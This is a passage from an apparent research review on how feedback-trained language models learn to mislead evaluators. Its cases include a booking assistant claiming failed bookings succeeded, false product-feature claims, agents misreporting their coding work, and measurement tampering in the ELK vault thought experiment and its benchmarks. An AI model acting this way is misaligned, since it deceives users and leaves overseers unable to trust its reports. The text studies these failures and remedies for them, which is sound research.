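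A control run supports the view that the limited reward caused this. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, correctness improved and evaluators approved far fewer wrong outputs than they did after ordinary RLHF. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell. On the stories, the reward didn't encourage good explanations, so the explanations were unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. The more accurate model therefore got too little credit. Overjustification can increase approval in this situation, but the experiment didn't test whether it would occur.

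Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had ranked flawed programs above sound ones 99.3 per cent of the time in a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their method did little better than chance on the models from this experiment, so success at catching deliberately trained deception is weak evidence that a method will catch errors that training has made persuasive by accident.

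The study didn't test a longer time limit, so it can't show how much of the effect more time would remove. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

### A judge that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the code and found a more serious problem. During training, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so they couldn't tell true claims about the plot from invented ones. The model being trained received only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether these openings were enough to answer the questions, and it classified about 88 per cent of the questions as unanswerable from them.

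A model in this position can't become much more accurate, but it can become more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward model, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had found. The models also settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98 per cent of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which meant switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because it can read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stopped falling because of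 the new model or the new instructions.

In their reply, printed in the critique, the original authors say the reward models' flaws are part of the design. They point out that many developers cut long inputs, and they argue that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check it. The comparison isn't exact, because a person with three minutes can still look up a quotation, which a judge without the story can't do. The original paper also doesn't mention this choice, though readers would have expected it to, since it presents its set-up as standard practice.

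The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, at least for the story questions, but it doesn't explain away the human evaluators' mistakes. They had the story, and the trained model's arguments still misled them more often than the earlier model's did. The original result is still reasonable evidence that training a model with a judge who can't see the facts produces arguments that also persuade people who can see them but are in a hurry.

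Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and repaired only one of the three settings. Their repaired model was still wrong 28 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers may be more convincing than the earlier model's. In programming, training had cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original study.

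### Facts the user never sees

In an earlier experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one scenario, the user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.

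Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking, to act as though it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of the trip. This closely matches the installer that hid failed CUDA installations. The behavior is deceptive inflation because it improved the ratings and increased the users' false beliefs. A longer time limit wouldn't have helped these users, because rereading the conversation would not reveal the tool's error.

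The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats tampering with logs, tests and other channels of observation as an advanced stage that models reach as training pressure grows. The assistant in the booking scenario didn't need to tamper with anything. The interface had already hidden the evidence, so the assistant only had to describe the outcome wrongly.

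The result depends a good deal on how the simulation works. The simulated users seem to have had almost no suspicion, and the conversations were only two exchanges long, so no user could arrive at the airport without a ticket and come back to complain. Williams and colleagues considered training on real users' ratings costly and possibly unethical, and did not do it. Their experiment shows what training does when users punish honest reports of failure and can't check false reports of success, but not how often real users behave this way.

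Williams and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. A filter for false statements could easily miss this, because a remark about the weather may be true.

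### Claims about unknown products

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what a model claims when it knows more than the user does. The title uses Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In their simulated shop, the assistant has a table of product features, sometimes incomplete, and the user sees only the prices. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted. They counted how often Llama-3-8B told the user that it did, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

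| What the table showed | Claimed the feature, before RLHF | Claimed the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80 per cent of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase according to the paper. The false claims about absent features, together with the higher ratings, fit deceptive inflation well. As in the booking scenario, the user lacked the information rather than the time to study it.

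The claims the assistant makes without any information are harder to classify. If the product happens to have the feature, the user isn't overestimating it, so the claim adds no concealed harm. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led from Peking University, compares the listener's belief with the system's own belief rather than with the truth. By that standard, a confident claim about an unknown feature can be deceptive even when it turns out to be true. A harm cost depends on the gap between the user's belief and the truth, though an assistant that makes such claims will cause harm whenever its guess is wrong.

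Liang and colleagues conclude that training had a larger effect when the facts were unknown, which is true of the odds of a positive claim but not of the rate. The odds rose about 21-fold when the facts were unknown and 16-fold when the feature was absent. The rate rose fourfold when the facts were unknown and almost sixfold when the feature was absent.

They also checked whether training had simply confused the model. They asked it multiple-choice questions to obtain its internal probability $p$ that a statement was true, recorded whether it claimed the statement was true ($y = 1$) or false ($y = 0$), and calculated

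$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 when claims follow the model's beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated to them. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF, which suggests that the model mostly stopped reporting what it believed. The index itself measures neither concealed nor overstated harm, because it doesn't involve the user's beliefs or the actual facts. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score near 0.

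Some of the misleading answers contained no false statements. Liang and colleagues use "paltering" for selective truths, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. They estimated how much worse off users were after each kind of misleading answer. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. An evaluator who checked each sentence against the facts would catch the unsupported claims but miss the paltering.

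Overjustification is possible here too. The assistant confirmed features that products really had more often than before, which would correct some underestimation. It also used more flowery language, which had no measurable effect on how well users chose. This would count as overjustification if users underrated good products less but ended up worse off overall. The published results don't separate underestimation from overestimation, so they can't show whether this happened.

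Much of the effect's size is probably due to the artificial shop. The RLHF models came from the same earlier project as the shopping scenarios, and the four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted each rose by less than 10 per cent on two other sets of questions. These kinds of language were also hard to identify. Human raters agreed with each other only slightly better than chance, and the AI judge matched the majority verdict between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The counts of positive claims are probably more reliable, because it is easier to judge whether an assistant said that a phone supports 5G than whether its wording was empty. Prompts can be a cause as well as training. When Liang and colleagues prompted models to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, unsupported claims rose by about 26 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

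### Harm in plain sight

Evaluators can give bad ratings even when they aren't missing information. In another of Williams and colleagues' scenarios, users told the assistant that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and rated it highly when it encouraged them. They could read all of the advice, but their ratings were bad because they wanted approval at that moment or depended too much on the assistant. Neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification covers this case, since both are defined for evaluators whose values are right and who are wrong only about what happened.

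When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful advice, the assistant also learned to give it to them and behave properly with everyone else. A developer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when the examples made up three quarters of the data.

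Paid annotators are somewhat safer in this respect. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it. It can therefore exploit only weaknesses that annotators share, such as having too little time.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) examined whether flattery can lead a model to tamper with its own reward. Williams and colleagues say the experiment used carefully designed sequences of training tasks and found tampering only in very rare cases. Wen and colleagues add that its rewards were deliberately flawed and that it didn't evaluate whether the model misled people. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can tamper with the measurement itself, but it measures neither of the two failures.

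### Misreporting by agents in 2026

AI agents now do much longer tasks, which makes both limits on evaluators more serious. Someone who asks for a large change to a program may read only the agent's final summary. Developers have started to test whether these summaries are honest, and they publish results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

The results have improved a lot. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flaws in code unreported. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 gives a rate of 4.6 per cent for dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such rates depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, so they don't show how often ordinary users receive a false summary. But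 a drop this large makes it hard to argue that training on human judgments must leave agents as misleading as the small models of 2024.

These are developers' findings about their own products, and the cards also report a tendency that could undermine them. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, reports that the model made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions. It also reports that the model occasionally considered how a grader would score its work without mentioning this in its visible reasoning, so an evaluator who read all of that reasoning would still miss these cases.

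Other tests measure what agents do rather than what they report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. An agent could pass this test and still describe its work inaccurately. In an update six days after publication, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The update also clarifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, which matters because a model could do well on a test that resembles its training and still mislead people about work that nobody thought to check.

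## A guarded diamond and the problem of asking the system what happened

If the storeroom robot reported its breakages truthfully, the harm cost could be based on its report, and the only harm still concealed would be harm the robot had also missed. But training shapes reports as well as actions, as it did with the booking assistant.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a system to report what it knows about facts its questioner can't check. They wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, and the problem is now usually called ELK, after the title.

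### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and machines. Nobody knows how to operate all of it, so a developer trains a model, the predictor, to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge some of these forecasts, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search program carries out the plan whose forecast the second model rates highest.

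One complicated plan might stop a robber, another might let him swap the diamond for a fake, and a third might let him tamper with the camera. The video looks the same in each case, so people give all three plans the same verdict, and their verdicts don't help the search select the one that keeps the diamond safe.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour them, but they don't want safety to depend on always having enough sensors to keep the system that runs the vault from deceiving people. A person who goes in to look is also a kind of sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates that person and writes the report itself.

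They propose asking the predictor instead. To forecast a picture that shows the diamond in place after it has been stolen, the predictor would almost certainly have to represent the tampering that produces the picture. The developer therefore adds a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the answer is "no", an evaluator can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

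### Two reporters with the same training score

The developer can train the reporter only on questions that people can answer correctly. These questions are about simple scenes, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The developer hopes the reporter will keep answering correctly when the scenes get harder.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues treat both the predictor and the person as Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network lists facts about the world and how probable each one is, given the facts that influence it. A person's network might have a single entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's might have an entry for what is at each point in space.

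A *direct translator* finds the diamond among the predictor's entries and converts its position into the person's terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the forecast video. In the storeroom, the two would answer "Did a crate break?" as follows.

| What happened | What the evaluator would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crate broke | No | No | No |
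| A crate broke in the doorway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A crate broke inside, out of sight | No | Yes | No |

If the training data contain only runs like the first two, both reporters get every question right, and more data of the same sort would never tell them apart. If the data also include a few runs like the third and the evaluator labels them "no", the human simulator gets the better score.

The harm cost depends heavily on whether training produces a direct translator or a human simulator as the reporter. Suppose the developer sets a harm cost of 10 for every breakage the reporter reports. A direct translator would report a hidden breakage, so the robot would receive the correct harm cost of 10. A human simulator would not report it, so the harm cost would be 0. That is worse than the harm cost of 1 the evaluator would have set unaided, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out the evaluator's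 10 per cent doubt.

### Three repairs and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test a proposed training method by looking for a possible world in which it fails. They reject the method if they find one, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works on systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show what could go wrong but give little idea of how often it would.

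A natural fix is to have someone operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the training labels. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator exploits flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and decides the diamond is safe. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that imitates the observer is now penalized in training. But a reporter could instead imitate an observer who checks for all hundred flaws, and it would match the operator's labels as well as a direct translator does. It would still miss a theft that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

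Better labels repeatedly run into this difficulty, so Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter for how it is built, for example for its complexity. When the predictor is small, a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to locate each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rule for finding "how many people are in the room" could be enormously long, and it gets longer as the predictor grows. The human model stays the same size, so at some point the human simulator becomes simpler.

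Another version penalises a reporter for waiting. The predictor works out the events before it works out the video that shows them. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but a human simulator needs the finished video. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has compromised the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still uncertain. A reporter that stops at that point and answers "safe" is faster than one that waits to find out.

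The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses proposals submitted by others, considers another idea, which is to check whether a reporter is useful for predicting people. Training could produce a human simulator so scrambled that it appears to be of little use for this, even though it still answers as a person would.

Christiano and colleagues still suspected that some combination of speed penalties and consistency checks might give honest reporters a real advantage. Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent.

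### Looking for faked measurements

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the vault problem testable. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether some outcome occurred. Sometimes every measurement is positive although the outcome didn't occur, and a detector has to pick out these cases.

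Each example in the diamond dataset is a short Python program. It puts a diamond object in a list called a vault, and then a protector takes one to four actions and a robber three to five. The program ends with three measurements of the vault: the greatest shine among its contents, the greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example with faked measurements, the protector has rewritten the vault's code so that the shine and the description always match a diamond's. The robber takes the diamond and leaves behind a rock of the same hardness.

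The detector learns from 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted examples without true labels. All three measurements are positive in half of the untrusted examples, and in a fifth of those the diamond is gone. An evaluator who relied on the measurements alone would therefore assign zero harm cost to a theft in one out of ten untrusted examples.

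Roger and colleagues built another dataset from stories that GPT-4 wrote about an AI with a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and reviewing the transactions. The true label is GPT-4's answer to whether the money is really there. In one story, the AI forges the bank's website and sends the auditor a deceptive email. In others, the AI commits fraud or hacks computers but really makes the money, so a detector can't succeed just by looking for criminal behaviour.

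Each example in a third, stranger dataset has a passage of text and a list of conditions, such as "technical content", each with changes to make to the passage if the condition is met. The detector has to say whether the passage meets the last condition. The measurements check only whether the changed text has the features that the last condition would have added, and earlier conditions may have added similar ones. Roger and colleagues admit that the dataset is very artificial, but it isolates the structure they care about, in which the expected evidence appears for the wrong reason.

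They scored detectors by the probability that a randomly chosen real success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. To estimate the best achievable performance, they trained a model on the true labels, which a developer wouldn't have. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of that model. On the diamond dataset, the model trained on true labels detected fakes easily, so the program contains the information needed to spot them. The difficulty is getting a model to use that information without being shown which examples are fake.

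In these 2023 results, no system learned to tamper. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering actions by hand or had GPT-4 invent them. This gave them true labels to score against, but the dataset was fixed, whereas a trained agent would look for tampering that the detector misses.

### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the informal argument about the two reporters into a theorem. The paper uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what. A diagram contains facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and a utility, which is the score that training tries to raise. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

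Their main example is an agent that uses a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed to answer questions about the weather. The developers have the same report, so they can score its answers about those three quantities. Nobody measured the sunshine, but the agent may be able to guess it because sunshine affects the measurements. The developers can't check that guess, so the diagram has no arrow from the sunshine to the utility.

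A fact is *latent* for someone who doesn't observe it directly, even if that person has all the data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator both a camera picture and the raw points from a laser scanner. The operator can't interpret the points, so the drone may estimate distances much more accurately than the operator can.

An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy under every change in conditions. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". The agent learns of this, and the developers score its answers against a different weather station. A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and works out the wind from the other measurements. Friedl and colleagues rely on a theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that in almost all environments of a suitable kind, an agent close to this standard must have learned a nearly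 correct causal model of its surroundings.

An answer is *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the agent's own best guess. In symbols, if the agent has information $x$ and its beliefs give probabilities $P_A$, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when

$$P_A(Y = y \mid x) \ge P_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every other value } \hat{y}.$$

A football referee who gives a wrong offside decision because his linesmen made a mistake is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who ignores his linesmen's accurate signals because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes.

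A developer would need to change this definition before using it to set a harm cost. A robot that thinks there is a 30 per cent chance it has broken a crate honestly answers that it hasn't. If the harm cost of a breakage is 10, the penalty based on that answer is 0, while the expected harm is 3. The developer would have to ask for probabilities, or for the expected harm itself. Friedl and colleagues say that other kinds of question would need other definitions, and they chose plain assertions because language models mostly produce those.

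### The impossibility theorem

Developers usually can't read an agent's beliefs to reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers to questions where they know the truth. Theorem 4.1 suggests this can work when the agent's information settles the answer. Above some level of capability, the agent's best guesses are then always right, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. Problems arise on questions the developers get wrong.

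Let $E$ be the evaluator's best guess about the answer and $D$ the answer the agent gives. The agent receives a training reward of 1 if $D = E$ and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the answer it expects the evaluator to believe is an *evaluation simulator*. It is the same as a human simulator, except that the evaluator may be another model.

Under Theorem 5.1, if an agent can learn to predict the mistakes evaluators make during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Suppose the developer asks the storeroom robot about 1,000 runs, and in five of them a crate broke where the evaluator couldn't see it and the evaluator says that none did. An honest robot scores 995 and an evaluation simulator scores 1,000. If the evaluator had instead pressed the wrong button at random five times, the robot couldn't have predicted which answers would be wrong. The truth would still have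 been its best guess about the evaluator's answer, so honesty would have been its best strategy.

The theorem is strict because a robustly capable agent takes every available point, whereas real training might not find a gain of five in a thousand. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answer affects only its score. This is reasonable for a weather reporter, but not for a system whose own choices cause the harm it is asked about.

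Theorem 5.2, the impossibility result, covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but is wrong in some situation that training doesn't include. The theorem also assumes that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training data, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these conditions, the training method may produce an evaluation simulator.

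The proof compares two goals:

- give the answer that is most likely to be true;
- give the answer that the evaluator believes.

In every training situation the evaluator is right, so the same answers are best for both goals. An agent that has a correct model of the world and pursues the evaluator's approval in every situation therefore gives the best possible answers by the standard of truth during training. It counts as robustly capable, and an indifferent method may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, it knowingly gives the wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but has learned the wrong goal.

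### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that if feedback depends only on what the agent does, and nothing else in the training method favours honest agents, nobody can be certain of getting an honest one. It gives no probability for the bad outcome, so it would still hold if training produced an evaluation simulator once in a million attempts.

Much of the conclusion follows directly from the assumption of indifference, since a training method that can't distinguish two agents and might produce either might produce the bad one. The proof adds that the evaluation simulator passes every test an honest agent passes, even with perfect feedback. The abstract's broader claim, that no behaviour-based method can produce an honest agent with certainty, goes beyond what the theorem proves. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, might happen to favour honest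 reporters, and developers with good evidence of this would no longer be in the position the theorem describes.

Some evidence points to a helpful tendency like this. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that when a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels, it avoided some of the weaker model's errors. But it copied others, and systematic errors, which Theorem 5.1 is about, seem harder to avoid than random ones.

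The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, because with them a developer could prefer one of two agents that answer identically. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to provide feedback. But access to the internals doesn't solve the problem on its own. The ELK report's penalties for complexity and slowness depend on the reporter's internal workings, and they have counterexamples too. Wen and colleagues' detector, which also read a model's internal activity, largely failed.

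Developers could also reduce the number of situations in which evaluators are wrong, for instance by using monitors that see the whole trajectory. The theorem still applies if even one such situation remains, but the harm an evaluation simulator can hide depends on how many remain and how much damage is possible in them.

### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flawed feedback but labels each training prompt with a description of how the evaluator judges. After training, the developer writes a label for a better evaluator than any described in training and hopes the model behaves accordingly. In the terms of the ELK report, a model that simulates an evaluator who knows everything the model knows would give the same answers as a direct translator.

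They tried this on two small models. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,300 responses on political topics, each slanted toward one of four positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labeled with its slant. They then tested it with a label for an unbiased response, which had not been used in training, and had another model compare its responses to requests from opposite sides.

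In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct checked a user's answers to one-digit additions. The model earned a reward of 1 for telling the user that a wrong answer was wrong. Harris and colleagues also deliberately rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers. This second reward, $s$, varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label gave $s$ as a percentage of its maximum. In the test, the label was 0 per cent, lower than any in training.

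In both experiments, one comparison group had no labels and another had labels shuffled at random.

| Measure | Original model | No labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed on politics | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Additions judged correctly | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| Wrong additions accepted | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |

The slanted data made the model much less even-handed on politics, and correct labels recovered a little under half of the loss. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the training responses, so Harris and colleagues take the result only as evidence of the effect's direction.

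The last row seems to give shares of all the additions, including those where the user was right, because its figure for the original model and the figure above it add up to 100. About half the users' answers were wrong, so the original model must have accepted nearly all the wrong ones, and the model trained with correct labels a bit over 40 per cent of them. The latter figure is an average over nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the label, and in the other three it stayed as agreeable as the original model.

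The addition experiment is an easier test than the vault would be. Without a label, agreeing with a wrong answer earned an average reward of 1, the same as correcting it, so training did not favour either response. With a label, correcting the user earned more whenever $s$ was below 1, which was half the time. The 0 per cent label was new, but training had already rewarded the correct behaviour for it. In the vault, no evaluator rewards the right answer about a theft that nobody can detect. The political experiment is closer to this case because none of its training labels corresponded to a balanced response, although the original model was already fairly even-handed.

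The method assumes that a model will interpret a label literally even when it describes an evaluator who has never existed. A model could instead learn to use the label as a clue to which real evaluator is scoring it, and treat "sees everything" as meaning the most careful evaluator in its training. Both readings fit the training data, so the problem in Theorem 5.2 applies to the label as much as to the answers. Harris and colleagues think, though they say they are uncertain, that models will take such labels seriously at least to some extent, because a label is useful whenever it contains information about the evaluator that the model couldn't otherwise work out. They also assume that developers can describe the flaws in their feedback more accurately than they can remove them, which is plausible for a known political slant but less so for harm that nobody has noticed.

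Roger and colleagues' diamond programs would make a harder test. A researcher could label each training example with the measurements that produced its score, then ask the system what verdict an inspector would give after opening the vault, and compare the answers with the diamond's true location.

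## An adviser rated after the outcome is known

A developer who can't rely on a system's own account can show evaluators more before they judge. Sometimes this is the only solution. In Example D.4 of Lang and colleagues, two outcomes look the same to evaluators, and no rule for judging them can make training choose the better one.

Suppose an adviser arranges insurance for a client. A sound policy is worth 10 to the client, a poor one 2 and no policy 0, and the client can't tell a sound policy from a poor one by reading it. The company that sells the sound policy rejects one applicant in a hundred, who ends up with no policy, while the company that sells the poor one accepts everyone. The adviser should apply for the sound policy, because that application is worth 9.9 on average, compared with 2 for the poor one.

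The poor policy always gives the client something. Because the client has to score both policies in the same way, the sound policy can never rank above both the poor policy and no policy at all.

Suppose an expert reads a random tenth of the policies and scores them at their true value, while the client gives the rest a score of 6, halfway between the two. The poor policy then averages 5.6 and the sound one 6.34. With these numbers, reading one policy in 130 would be enough to put the sound one ahead, though possibly by too little to affect training. A client who makes a claim doesn't need the expert, because the insurer's answer shows which kind of policy it was.

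### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), applies this idea to chatbots that give advice. The project also built the simulated shop that *Machine Bullshit* later used. In ordinary RLHF, users rate an adviser at the end of the conversation, before the advice has had any effect. Their rating is partly a prediction, and the adviser's own words shape it. In RLHS, the user makes a decision, a language model called the *world model* simulates the consequences, and then the evaluator gives a rating.

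Let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the user can expect in state $s$, given what someone in state of mind $z$ would do. Liang and colleagues compare two quantities:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

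The foresight value averages over the user's beliefs $b$, which depend on the conversation. The hindsight value averages over the world model's beliefs $P^W$, which don't depend on the conversation as long as the developer keeps it out of the world model's prompt. An adviser that describes a 4K television as 8K raises the foresight value by changing what the user believes, but it can change the hindsight value only by getting the user to buy something else.

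In practice, the evaluator sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a pleasant manner could still raise the adviser's rating.

### The simulated shop

In the shop, a customer chooses among three products in a category such as televisions or laptops. Each product has eight features, which the customer has to ask the chatbot about. Every customer strictly requires one feature. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying a product without the required feature has a utility of −1. Buying a suitable product has a utility equal to the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,860 when the cheapest 8K set costs $1,438 gets a utility of 0.77.

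With *partial hindsight*, the customer learns only about the chosen product, while *oracle hindsight* gives the customer the full set of facts. Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as advisers. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the customer, evaluator and world model, and compared its experiences in two shops. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each task.

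They used both direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a learned reward model. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the evaluator judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
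| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of customers bought something unsuitable, since no purchase scores below −1. Nearly all of them were delighted at the time. When the adviser was rated in hindsight, the average customer ended up slightly better off than someone who bought nothing. Liang and colleagues report that satisfaction and utility aligned under oracle hindsight, and that partial hindsight also helped with restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

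The weaker world model in the third row was the adviser's own base model. It simulated outcomes less accurately, yet most of the improvement remained, which fits the theory. An adviser can't gain by persuading a customer of something false if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the customer believes.

Training in the shop also changed how Llama-3-8B answered unrelated questions. Its average accuracy on TrustLLM, a set of tests for invented facts, was 44 per cent before training, 43 per cent after ordinary RLHF and 50 per cent after training with hindsight. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, another such set, its accuracy was 57 per cent before training, 50 per cent after ordinary RLHF and 58 per cent after training with hindsight.

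### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with the help of a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate judgments or partial hindsight. The participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot questions, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

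| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for a harm cost. People rated the misleading adviser as highly as the better one until they learned what they had bought. A developer who collected only first ratings would have had no reason to prefer either model, and asking more people would not have helped.

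The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers generated the chatbots' answers in advance, so it tested twenty sets of answers rather than 200 separate conversations. The p-value for the difference in utility, about 4 in 100 million, mostly rules out chance differences between participants, but it is weaker evidence that the difference would hold in other scenarios. The participants were also shopping to meet somebody else's requirement, with no money at stake.

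A second study checked whether the simulated evaluator resembled real ones. In ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people, Llama-3.1-70B preferred the same shop as the majority every time. An evaluator that agreed with the majority only three times in four would still match it in all ten scenarios about 6 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence.

### What the simulation leaves out

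Liang and colleagues themselves found a gap in partial hindsight. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, as cheaply as possible. One suitable machine cost $950 and another $770. The adviser trained on partial hindsight told the customer that only the $950 machine met the requirement. The customer bought it, and it did have adjustable racks. The simulated outcome didn't show that the customer could have saved $180.

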